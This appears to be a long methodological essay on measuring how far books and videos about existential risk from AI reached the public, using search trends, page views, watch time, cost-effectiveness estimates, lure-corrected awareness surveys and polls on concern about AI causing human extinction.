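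The way people look up books has also changed since *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Some now ask a chatbot, and Google Trends doesn't count those questions. It also excludes searches made by Google's own AI features. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could therefore score lower than *Superintelligence* did at its launch even if just as many people were curious about it. Searches indicate only curiosity, so finding out whether people agreed with a book takes an opinion poll.

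### Comparing searches before and after publication

A single graph with a bump near a publication date proves little. The following procedure makes the comparison harder to fool:

1. Choose the terms, the country and the window before opening a graph, and write them down. If each unrelated term has a 5 percent chance of jumping in the right week, someone who tries twenty of them has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that did.
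2. Use a baseline that ends before the publicity starts. For *What We Owe the Future* that means before March 2022, when leading effective altruists were already asking people to pre-order.
3. Mark the publication date in each country and any other event that could move the same searches.
4. Add a control term that those other events should affect and the book should not.
5. Compare the baseline with the launch weeks, and then with the period three to six months later.

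Checking where searches settle after a launch often changes the conclusion. If a term goes from 4 searches per million to 20 at the launch and then settles at 5, the peak is five times the baseline, but the lasting rise is only 25 percent. A graph of the launch month alone would show the spike but not the much smaller lasting rise.

For most of these works, the third step turns up something awkward.

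| Work | Published | Other events nearby |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 (Britain) | Elon Musk's tweet about the book in August; Stephen Hawking's warning about AI in December |
| *The Precipice* | 5 March 2020 | The World Health Organization calls Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March |
| *What We Owe the Future* | August 2022 (United States) | The crypto exchange FTX files for bankruptcy on 11 November; OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
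| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | President Trump announces sweeping tariffs on 2 April |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September 2025 | An open letter calls for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October |

*The Precipice* is the hardest case because the pandemic could have sent people looking for "existential risk" even without the book. Suppose, using invented figures, that searches for that phrase rose from 4 to 10 per million in the spring of 2020, while searches for the control term, "doomsday", rose from 30 to 60. Searches for the phrase grew by a factor of 2.5 and searches for the control doubled, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for the book and anything else that affected only the phrase. This calculation relies on the untestable assumption that Covid would have raised searches for both terms in the same proportion.

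The collapse of FTX in November 2022 gave reporters and the public a new reason to look up MacAskill and longtermism. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and MacAskill had advised the company's charitable fund. Trends combines searches prompted by the scandal with those prompted by the book, so any rise that month should not count towards the book's reach.

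Musk's tweet was about *Superintelligence*, so a researcher who subtracted its effect would be subtracting part of the book's effect. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is more useful as a benchmark. This single sentence, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the books was new at the time. Researchers could compare the rise in searches after the statement with the rise after a bestseller's launch.

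Different publication dates across countries can also help explain a rise in searches. *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States on 16 August 2022 and in Britain on 1 September. If British searches rose only in September, the British launch probably caused the rise. If they rose in August, British readers were probably responding to American podcasts and articles. Daily comparisons need some care because Trends uses Coordinated Universal Time for periods of thirty days or more, so a search made in California on Tuesday evening counts as Wednesday's.

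### Wikipedia views and press coverage

Wikipedia publishes the actual number of times people opened each article on each day since July 2015, with known bots filtered out. It also has separate articles on superintelligence and on Bostrom's book, which removes much of the ambiguity found in Google Trends data.

Page-view counts measure page loads, so one person who returns three times can add three views. Views that arrive through an alternative title count under that title unless the researcher adds them in. If volunteers wrote an article months after a book came out, its counts don't cover the launch. The series also starts a year too late to cover the launch of *Superintelligence*. Older counts exist, but they include a lot of automated traffic.

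The most useful comparison for tracing influence is between views of a book's Wikipedia article and views of the article on its subject. If *The Precipice* brought new people to the idea of existential risk, views of the general article should have risen with views of the book's article and stayed higher afterwards. Wikipedia also releases monthly totals of how many readers click from one article to another. These could show how many people went from the article on Ord's book to the one on existential risk, although they exclude people who went from one to the other through Google.

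A researcher can build an index of news coverage, much like a search index, by picking a fixed list of outlets, searching a news archive for the title together with the author's surname, and dividing the hits by all the stories those outlets ran. Syndicated copies of one article should count once. The researcher also needs to read a sample of the hits to estimate how many are about the book. If 40 of 50 sampled hits are, then 200 hits represent about 160 stories.

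Articles by a book's own author should be counted separately from press coverage. MacAskill wrote a guest essay on longtermism for the New York Times in August 2022, and counting it as coverage would confuse publicity for his book with the response to it. Of the measures in this section, press coverage comes closest to measuring elite attention, because journalists and editors decide what to run, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how many people noticed the book.

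### What counts as a view

Video platforms define a view differently. TikTok counts one as soon as a video starts to play. Since March 2025 YouTube has done the same for its short vertical videos, and it counts replays too. For longer videos, YouTube has never published an exact threshold. Netflix divides the total hours watched by the running time, so two people who each watch half a film count as one view.

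Figures that 80,000 Hours published for its YouTube channel, AI in Context, show how much the definition matters. The charity's first long video was a dramatic retelling of *AI 2027*. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, and the average viewer had watched 29 percent of it. By Netflix's method that would be about

8.9 million × 0.29 ≈ 2.6 million views.

Watch time is a better measure than views because it doesn't depend on a platform's threshold for counting a view. A million people who scroll past after two seconds add about 560 hours, while a million who stay for half an hour add 500,000. Watch time also avoids the bias toward shorter videos in percentages watched. The channel's second video, about the episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", was shorter than the *AI 2027* video and held people for a higher percentage of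 its length, 35 percent. But its 2.7 million views produced 419,000 hours, or about 9.3 minutes per view, against 9.4 minutes for the *AI 2027* video.

Watch time doesn't distinguish new viewers from devoted ones. Someone who watches videos about *AI 2027* on five channels is counted in all five totals. Watch time also doesn't show who was watching. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it lacked good data on who its viewers were and whether they did anything differently afterwards.

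### Cost per viewer-minute

Funders want to know how much attention their money buys. The simplest measure divides minutes watched by dollars spent. The *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including 450 hours of staff time, so it produced about

1.4 million × 60 ÷ 160,000 = 525 viewer-minutes per dollar.

The second video, made by the same team, cost slightly more and produced about 144 minutes of viewing per dollar. That was less than a third of the first video's figure, though the first had been out for three months longer. Before the first video launched, the charity had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, which would have meant between one and three minutes per dollar if people had watched for just as long. An average over a few videos therefore depends heavily on whether one of them was a hit.

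Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, made the first public attempt to compare AI safety channels in this way. They wanted an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its cost-effectiveness calculations. A script collected the views and length of every video on each channel. Where creators didn't supply their own data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33 percent of each video. Costs were net of income from advertising and sponsors, and included a market salary for creators who worked unpaid.

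They then multiplied the minutes by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

Qa is the value of the audience, set at 1 for a person chosen at random worldwide. Abramovitch suggested it could reach a billion for a video that only the US president watched. Qf measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to the videos of Robert Miles, one of the earliest AI safety YouTubers. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

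A commenter's figures for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, show how much the weights can change a score. The film had 507,000 views, which makes 4.56 million minutes if people watched a third of it on average. Its director had won a $20,000 prize for it, and treating the prize as the cost gives 228 minutes per dollar. The combined weights in the study ranged from 0.1 to 12, so the film could score anywhere from 23 to about 2,700.

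Good channels produced around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes from people paid the world's average wage to watch, or about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. A Super Bowl advertisement also provided about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after tripling to account for its mostly American audience. These three figures aren't quite comparable with those for the channels, because the wage and YouTube figures have no quality weights and all three leave out the cost of making something to show.

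Mox's funding pitch, *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, soon used the estimate. It cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in support of a programme for twenty new video makers, and called this remarkably efficient compared with most awareness campaigns.

Several creators replied that their numbers were wrong. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, had supplied views but not watch time, and the study's estimate of watch time was about ten times too low. Correcting it raised the result from 18 to 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants, but the study put the channel's cost at $1 million, including the value of unpaid work. Miles also said the study had left out popular videos made for another channel, Computerphile, and estimated that the corrections would raise the score by a factor of 12 to 15. Abramovitch defended counting unpaid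 time as a cost, arguing that otherwise a creator could look efficient just by not drawing a salary for a while.

The 33 percent assumption also favoured podcasts, as people stayed for only 12 percent of the length of Trazzi's most popular ones. Some podcasts had also bought views through advertising. Trazzi suggested detecting bought views by comparing likes with views. For example, 50 likes on 20,000 views is 0.25 percent, which Trazzi estimated was 20 to 40 times lower than normal. Abramovitch and Chen did not object to buying views, as long as the price was included in the costs.

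The audience weights have weaker support than the minutes. Miles got the highest weight largely because the roughly fifty people Abramovitch asked about AI safety YouTubers all named him first. Most of them were at Mox or a regular San Francisco social event. Three people also told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is more relevant. But everyone in this circle could know of Miles even if most of his viewers were very different people, such as teenagers.

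Other commenters questioned the unit itself. One preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching an hour-long one, because the most important points come first. By total minutes the longer video wins, 240 million to 200 million. Suppose instead that a viewer's benefit grows with the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched. Then the short video wins easily:

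100 million × ln(3) ≈ 110 million, against 4 million × ln(61) ≈ 16 million.

Abramovitch replied that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and that hardly anyone has ever acted because of a one-minute clip. The channels' rankings depend on the measure used. When a commenter ranked them by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36. A ranking that combined views and minutes, using the study's original data, put AI in Context first and the clips fifth.

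Counting what viewers do would avoid some of these problems. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video with the campaign group ControlAI solely to get people to email their political representatives about AI. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. According to Trazzi, a video that the much larger channel Rational Animations also made with ControlAI led to far fewer emails. An email to a legislator is better evidence of policy uptake than half an hour of viewing, but counting emails favours videos that ask for them and would miss the effect of a video that started someone on a slow change of career.

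It is harder to estimate how much attention a dollar buys in print. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles in newspapers and magazines, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar by assuming that each reader spends 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. Reader numbers came mostly from circulation figures, which the founder admitted may be too high, since few people who get a newspaper read every article in it.

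### The audiences of AI 2027 and The AI Doc

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within weeks of the launch of *AI 2027*, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched its authors' interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The AI Futures Project later cited about a million unique visitors in an appeal to donors. Web statistics usually identify a visitor by browser or device, so someone who opened the site on a phone and then on a laptop may count twice. The count may also include people who left after the first paragraph.

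People probably spent more time watching the 80,000 Hours video than they spent on the website in those first weeks. To match the video's 1.4 million hours of viewing, a million visitors would each have had to read for 84 minutes. Many people who know the story of *AI 2027* may therefore know it from a video, possibly including the politicians who later said they had read it.

The video's success seems to have come partly from the scenario itself, not only from the production, because *AI 2027* also drew viewers on other channels with their own audiences and styles. A video about it by a YouTuber called Mithuna did 8.1 times as well as the channel's average, and the BBC World Service also had an unusual hit with the subject. The charity had help that a new channel normally lacks, including a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, but links from outside YouTube brought in only 4 percent of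 the video's traffic.

These numbers are large compared with the time people spend reading a book. Abramovitch used a round figure of 1,000 minutes to read one. At that rate, 1.4 million hours equals 84,000 people reading a whole book, which is near the top of the range that traders on Manifold favoured for first-year sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many buyers never finish a book, so people may well have spent more time on the video than on the book. However, 80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of its video was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website. At the reported cost of $0.11 per hour watched, the equivalent of one reading hour would cost between $0.33 and $33.

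Feature films, unlike web videos, have public ticket sales figures. In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks experts about the dangers and promise of AI. The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to The Numbers' page on *The AI Doc*, it took $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks. Receipts in the second weekend were 61 percent lower than in the first.

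At an assumed $12 a ticket, the film sold about 106,000 tickets in two weeks, including about 68 per cinema over the three-day opening weekend. If everyone stayed for all 104 minutes, audiences spent about 184,000 hours watching it, roughly an eighth of the time people spent on the 80,000 Hours video. Cinema audiences had paid and sat down to watch, so they probably watched more attentively than the video's viewers.

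The film went on sale for home viewing in April and reached Netflix in September. Hundreds of millions of people could now conveniently see it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The organisation, whose co-founders appear in the film, was encouraging supporters to share it and hold screenings. Its figure is for people with access to the services, and access varied by country. A reader in Australia replied the same day that the Amazon and YouTube versions weren't available there.

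The streaming charts give a tighter upper limit. Netflix (2026) reported that its top English-language film in the week of 14 to 20 September, *Tyler Perry's Why Did I Get Married Again?*, had 9.7 million views. *The AI Doc* cannot have had more than that on Netflix that week, and a documentary about AI probably had far fewer. Twice a year, Netflix also publishes viewing hours for nearly everything it offers, and the report for the second half of 2026 should give a much better figure.

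## Surveying how many people have heard of the ideas and authors

Viewing hours measure how long a video played, but researchers have to ask people to learn what they remembered a month later. Asking "Have you heard of X?" produces estimates of awareness that are several times too high when X is obscure.

Pollsters have studied this problem most closely with effective altruism, a movement MacAskill helped to found. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In early 2025 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 12 percent of American adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. Only 1 or 2 percent could give an explanation suggesting that they really had.

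### Why people claim to know things they don't

The 12 percent is claimed awareness, the share of people who say they have heard of something, before anyone checks whether they have. Few of those who wrongly say yes are lying. Some don't want to look ignorant, and others recognise the words "effective" and "altruism" and assume they have heard the phrase before. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (Rethink Priorities, November 2023) adds that some people seem to confuse the term with ideas from biology, such as reciprocal altruism.

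Respondents may also confuse similar names. *Pulse 2024*, a later post in the series, found that the Humane League was the best-known organisation linked to the movement. This surprised one reader, who wondered whether people were thinking of the Human League, a pop group. The researchers thought a mix-up with the Humane Society was more likely.

These mistakes matter most when few people know the real thing. If a is the share who have truly heard of something, and f is the share of everyone else who claim to have, then

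claimed awareness = a + (1 − a) × f.

If 1 percent of people have heard of an idea or author, and 11 percent of the rest wrongly say they have, a survey would show about 12 percent awareness, and eleven of every twelve people who said yes would be wrong. If 60 percent had heard of it, the same error rate would raise the result only to 64 percent.

### The corrected procedure

Rethink Priorities has refined its method since 2022. A researcher could use it for longtermism, for an author or for a book title:

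1. Put the term in a long list, and don't reveal what the survey is about. In April 2022, effective altruism appeared among 19 unrelated terms. People who know that a question concerns charity can guess the meaning much more easily.
2. Include well-known, rare and invented items. An invented one is a lure item, which shows how many people claim to know things that do not exist.
3. Ask everyone who picks the term whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and ask those who do to explain it in their own words.
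4. Grade the explanations without seeing the respondents' age, education or politics.
5. Remove bots, duplicates and people who answer carelessly.
6. Adjust the results to match the adult population.

The main decoy is "Globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers made up. It returned no Google results in 2023, yet 8 percent of Americans claimed to have heard of it in 2024 and again in 2025. The 2022 survey instead used a real but very rare term, "gastronomic realism", and left the invented names until the end. The researchers worried that people who spotted a fake would become suspicious and look up the other items.

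Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the report on the first wave of a repeated national survey, defines two grades of awareness, stringent and permissive. Stringent awareness requires an unambiguous reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. Permissive awareness also includes people who only allude to the ideas. Definitions that respondents copied or lightly reworded from the internet count toward neither. In 2024 a trained coder and a language model each graded the answers, and the team reviewed the cases where the two disagreed.

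The grades reflect how confident the researchers are that someone has come across the term, not how well the person understands it. Someone who knows only that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, believed in effective altruism passes the stringent test, while a person who writes that it means helping people effectively may not, because anyone could work that out from the words.

Of the 8,034 people who began the 2024 survey, 4,890 remained after data cleaning. Of the rest, 2,407 quit or failed early attention checks, 420 looked like bots, duplicates or fraud, and 317 repeatedly picked fake items or failed to pick things that almost everyone knows.

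The last step corrects for who answers surveys. Suppose 60 percent of respondents have degrees, compared with 40 percent of adults, and awareness is 2 percent among graduates and 0.5 percent among everyone else. The raw result is 1.4 percent, but the right figure for the population is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 percent.

Pulse adjusts for age, sex, income, education, race, party and place together. There are far more combinations of these characteristics than there are respondents, so the researchers first model how each characteristic relates to awareness, then apply the predictions to census figures. The adjustment cannot correct for every way people who join online survey panels differ from those who don't.

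### Results from 2022 to 2025

In October 2023, YouGov (2023) reported that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Its question did not include fake items as lures or ask respondents for an explanation. Rethink Priorities ran a survey the same week. The table lists Rethink Priorities' four main surveys alongside three YouGov polls.

| Survey dates | Pollster | Sample | Claimed | Permissive | Stringent |
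|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Rethink Priorities | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| July 2022 | YouGov | 1,000 | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| November 2022 | YouGov | 1,000 | 28% | Not tested | Not tested |
| October 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| October 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
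| February–April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

The two pollsters' October 2023 figures for claimed awareness are fairly close. YouGov's margin of error was about 4 points, and Rethink Priorities estimated 16 percent, with a range of 13 to 20.4. Most of the gap between 22 percent and 1 percent arises when people have to explain what they said they knew.

People who falsely claim to have heard of an idea also distort what a poll reports about opinions of it. YouGov found that 81 percent of people who said they had heard of effective altruism approved of it after reading a one-sentence definition. If most of them had never heard of it, they were mainly approving of the definition. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of the 39 people who met the stringent standard in 2024 felt positive about effective altruism and 38 percent felt negative, but a sample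 this small gives only a rough idea.

The fall from 2.6 percent to about 1 percent probably overstates any real decline in awareness of effective altruism. The researchers recruited respondents from the online panel Prolific in 2022 and from another panel, CloudResearch, in 2024, and they added checks against copied answers between the two surveys. People also became less likely to claim other kinds of knowledge. For example, 20 percent recognised the writer and podcaster Sam Harris in 2022, compared with 12 percent in 2025. The two Pulse waves are much easier to compare with each other, and they show no reliable change in awareness of the movement.

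### Do the checks remove too much?

One objection is that lures overcorrect. If 8 percent of people claim to know a term that doesn't exist, it is tempting to treat 8 percent as the error rate for every term and solve the earlier formula for a. For effective altruism, that gives

(0.12 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08) ≈ 4 percent.

But longtermism, which 5 percent claimed to know, would come out at about minus 3 percent, so the error rate clearly varies by term. Fewer people may falsely claim to know "longtermism" because it is a single odd word, whereas "globally neutral advocacy" consists of three familiar words that sound as if they belong together.

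Rethink Priorities avoids this problem by not subtracting the lure rate. It uses lures as a warning and bases its estimates on the explanations. It excludes people who repeatedly pick fake items, some of whom may also know the real term, but this probably had little effect on the 2024 results. Of the 4,890 respondents, 73 reached either grade, or 1.5 percent before weighting. Even if 5 percent of the 317 people excluded at the last stage had been aware, adding all 317 back would raise the figure to only 1.7 percent.

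A better objection is that people can know more than they can put into words. Someone may have heard MacAskill on a podcast, absorbed the general idea and then typed something too vague to count. The permissive grade counts some of these people. In 2023 the researchers also tried an easier test, showing other respondents a definition and asking whether they knew the term, the ideas, both or neither. About 15 percent claimed to know the term, but only 5 percent claimed to know both it and the ideas. That 5 percent is still higher than the 3 percent who passed the permissive test. Some of the difference may come from people who could recognise a definition but not write one, and some may come from additional false claims.

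Surveys can also overstate awareness. Many people in the 2022 survey gave a passable definition but admitted working it out from the words, and others apparently looked it up. About 10 percent of those who met the stringent standard also claimed to know gastronomic realism, compared with 2.8 percent of the whole sample. Some may have known the term from reading obscure philosophy, but the researchers thought the figure was too high to explain that way and concluded that even the stringent estimate was probably inflated.

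A sceptical reader of the 2022 results thought the true figure was closer to 0.1 percent. The researchers replied that this would mean only about 50 Americans had heard of the movement for each one moderately involved in it, which seemed too few. Both sides agreed that the claimed figure was much too high.

### Longtermism, MacAskill and Bostrom

Pulse covers terms, people and organisations, but its results include no figures for the four book titles, so the closest evidence is for longtermism and the authors' names. Rethink Priorities reported that in 2025, 5 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than the 8 percent who chose the invented phrase. The researchers did not ask respondents to explain longtermism, so the share who really knew the term is unknown. If checking reduced the figure in the same proportion as it did for effective altruism, from 12 percent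 to 1 or 2 percent, it would be under 1 percent.

About 1 to 2 percent of people said they recognised MacAskill's name, and a similar share said they recognised Bostrom's. Around the same share claimed to recognise an invented person, who was called Jim Spacer in the 2024 wave. Some people may still have heard of the two men, since one name may attract more false claims than another. But claimed recognition is roughly an upper limit on real recognition, because people seldom deny knowing a name they know. So at most about one American in fifty would have recognised either name on a list, eleven years after *Superintelligence* was published and nearly three years after *What We Owe the Future*.

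Pulse can detect when a name is widely known. Between the two waves, recognition of OpenAI rose 7 points to 62 percent, and recognition of FTX fell 3 points to 16 percent.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

A book could still have reached many people without moving these figures. Suppose that 1 percent of adults can explain an idea, and that researchers interview 5,000 people before a book comes out and another 5,000 afterwards. The first survey should find about 50 people who know the idea, give or take 7. The standard error of the difference between the two surveys is

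√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

The real change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.56 percentage points, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting it with the usual 5 percent significance test. The United States has about 267 million adults, so roughly 1.5 million more would have to learn the idea.

Now suppose that all of the 100,000 copies attributed to *What We Owe the Future* went to different American adults, that none of them knew the idea beforehand, and that every one read the book and remembered it. Awareness would rise by

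100,000 ÷ 267 million ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

That is about a fifteenth of the smallest change the surveys could reliably detect. A sample of 5,000 would contain about two of these readers, and detecting the rise would take around 1.1 million respondents in each wave. The real number of new American readers must be lower, because the sales figure is worldwide and some buyers already belonged to the movement.

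Books also reach people who never buy them, through interviews, reviews and conversation. For the surveys to detect an effect, about fifteen Americans per copy would have to learn the idea well enough to explain it. That could happen with a book that dominated the news for weeks, but it is a lot to expect from a work of moral philosophy.

Weighting makes changes even harder to detect, because giving some respondents more influence than others makes the results noisier. This increase in variance is called the design effect. In a survey about AI, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 adults, so they provided about as much information as 790 equally weighted ones. The same design effect would multiply the smallest detectable change by √1.67, or about 1.3, bringing it to 0.72 percentage points, or 1.9 million people. Pulse's model-based adjustment works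 differently, so this is only an indication.

A null result can therefore rule out a very large effect. If two simple surveys of 5,000 people both found exactly 1 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 0.4 points, and a researcher could say that the number of Americans who knew the idea had probably not grown by more than a million. The researcher could not tell whether a book had 5,000 attentive readers or 500,000. Comparing the surveys also measures only the net change. If people forgot the idea as fast as new readers learned it, awareness would stay level, even though it would have fallen without the book.

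### What We Owe the Future between two surveys

MacAskill's book came out in August 2022, between Rethink Priorities' first survey and its October 2023 survey. Awareness of effective altruism did not rise between the two surveys on any of the three measures, although the book's publicity and the collapse of FTX in the same period should both have raised it. Neither seems to have made the movement well known.

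The comparison can't support much more than that. The 2023 survey divided its 1,300 respondents between two formats, so only about 650 had to explain the term. With a second sample that small, the surveys could reliably have detected only a rise of at least about 1.8 percentage points, or nearly 5 million adults. They could therefore have missed a million Americans learning about effective altruism from the book and its publicity. The book was also mainly about longtermism, and Pulse has no figures on that until two years after publication.

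Recognition of MacAskill's name can be compared more directly, although the surveys did not ask respondents to explain who he was. Four months before the book came out, 2.1 percent of respondents recognized his name, compared with about 2 percent in 2024 and between 1 and 2 percent in 2025. Recognition of Harris fell by two-fifths over the same years, so the change of panel may have hidden a small rise for MacAskill, but a large rise would still be visible.

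In YouGov's uncorrected polls, familiarity with effective altruism rose from 16 percent in July 2022 to 28 percent in November. The book was launched between the two polls, so the rise could be mistaken for its effect. But twelve points is about 32 million adults, more than 300 times the book's rumoured worldwide sales. The rise is too large to be sampling error, but the timing and context of the question could explain it. YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022) shows that the company ran the November poll a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In the published results, the question about effective altruism follows one about Bankman-Fried and four about cryptocurrency. People who had just seen or heard about the scandal may have felt that they ought to know the term.

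Few people seem to have connected FTX with effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which brought together surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports that about 99 percent of people aware of effective altruism did not mention FTX. On university campuses, 13 of 233 students who had encountered the movement mentioned it. The movement remained obscure, although Bankman-Fried became far better known than any of the authors, and 20 percent of Americans still claimed to recognise his name in 2025.

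### Awareness of AI risk, with or without the books

No results from a 2026 wave of Pulse seem to be public. The 2025 wave ended in the month *AI 2027* appeared and five months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it could serve as a baseline for both if Rethink Priorities repeated its questions. Newer polls mostly use the uncorrected method. For example, Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which of ten technology companies they had heard of, with no follow-up question.

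The format of a survey question alone can greatly change how many people appear to have heard of someone. In Pulse 2025, 18 percent of people picked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, when asked which names on a list they had heard of. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that only 31 percent called themselves unfamiliar with Altman in April 2026, which implies 69 percent knew the name. Altman surely became better known in between, but Verasight had asked for people's opinions of technology executives, and 24 percent answered "neither favorable nor unfavorable", an easy choice for someone who doesn't know who Altman is.

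One series of surveys tries to measure awareness of an idea without relying on people to recognize a term. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, open questions found that 7 percent of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. This is probably the most relevant measure for Bostrom's book and for Yudkowsky and Soares's, since readers can remember a book's argument after forgetting its title and author.

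The author calls the method rough and puts little weight on the 24 percent by itself. The latest survey had 300 respondents from Prolific, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points, and some of them contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. Still, if the earlier samples were about as large, the rise from 7 to 15 percent by April 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Awareness of the idea roughly doubled during those sixteen months, although none of the five works came out in that time. The period began just after ChatGPT's release, and leading AI scientists issued their public warnings during it. The older books could have contributed indirectly if the people giving the warnings, or the journalists reporting them, had read Bostrom.

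A book's effect is also harder to detect when more people already know about the risk. At 15 percent awareness, two surveys of 5,000 people can reliably detect a change of about 2 percentage points, or more than 5 million American adults. Even 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027*, which has 8.9 million views worldwide, would have a detectable effect only if more than half of those views came from different American adults who hadn't known about the risk before and could explain it afterwards.

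### Educated people and elites

In 2025, awareness of effective altruism was higher among people with more education and higher incomes, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it. Graduates of a select group of universities were more aware than other graduates. In the 2022 survey, 11.7 percent of people with a postgraduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7 percent of those who had only finished high school. *Pulse 2024* said that other surveys by the same researchers suggested average awareness of over 10 percent at elite American universities.

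Vocabulary could explain part of this pattern, because educated people are better at guessing what "effective altruism" means and at writing a convincing answer. But the gap is also wide under the stringent standard, which people seldom meet by guessing. One would expect this pattern because the movement has recruited on elite campuses for years.

For policy uptake, awareness among graduates of the most selective universities matters more than the national average. If they make up 2 percent of adults and a book doubles awareness among them from 10 to 20 percent, national awareness rises by only 0.2 points, well below what two surveys of 5,000 people can detect.

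Surveying elites directly would take far fewer people. About 200 respondents in each wave are enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent. But a representative sample is hard to get. Legislative aides and civil servants rarely join online panels, those who agree to answer may be the ones already interested in the subject, and there are often no reliable population figures to weight them against. University alumni are easier to survey but a poor substitute, since most never work in government.

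A survey of officials would need lures and explanations too, perhaps more than a survey of the public, because professionals have more reason to avoid looking ignorant. It should also ask whether officials first came across the idea in a book or through someone they knew.

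## Testing whether exposure changes opinion

A person can fear extinction from AI without having heard of any of the books. In spring 2026, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about the possibility. A year earlier, only 1 to 2 percent had recognised Bostrom's name on a list, and about as many MacAskill's. Even if everyone who recognised either name was worried, about nine in ten worried people would have recognised neither.

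Awareness and belief can also move in opposite directions. Small surveys with open questions put awareness of existential risk from AI at 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent a year later. YouGov's measure of concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent by the end of 2024. Many people who said they were concerned had probably never thought about the subject before a pollster raised it.

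Researchers can test whether a book changed what people believe in three ways. The weakest is to compare polls from before and after its release, because anything else that happened in between could have changed the answers. Comparing readers with non-readers identifies who read the book, but people who choose a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably differed from everyone else before they opened it. A randomised experiment, in which chance decides who reads or watches something, solves both problems, but participants usually read only a few sentences that they would never have sought out on their own.

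### Polls before and after a release

Polls can be compared only if the question stays the same, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question that April and repeated it in November. MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the result from late 2024. YouGov (2025) published two more results, and YouGov (2026) published another.

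| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, 22 March |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, 17 November |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | None obvious |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% | None obvious |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | *AI 2027*, 3 April |
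| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | *The AI Doc* opens in cinemas, 27 March |

The highest reading came when none of the books was new, but ChatGPT and the open letter were in the news.

*AI 2027* appeared between the two polls that showed a rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025, but its early website visitors could account for only a small part of that rise. Six points is about 16 million American adults, and the website had about a million visitors worldwide in its first weeks. Even if all of them had been American adults who became worried after reading it, the figure would have risen by only 0.4 points.

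The other answers in the same polls also count against crediting *AI 2027*. Between March and June, the share of people who were very concerned rose from 58 to 63 percent for deepfakes, from 41 to 46 percent for a decline in face-to-face contact, and from 45 to 50 percent for dependence on technology. A story about companies racing to build superintelligence gives people little reason to worry about face-to-face contact. Americans probably became gloomier about AI in general, and concern about extinction rose along with the other concerns.

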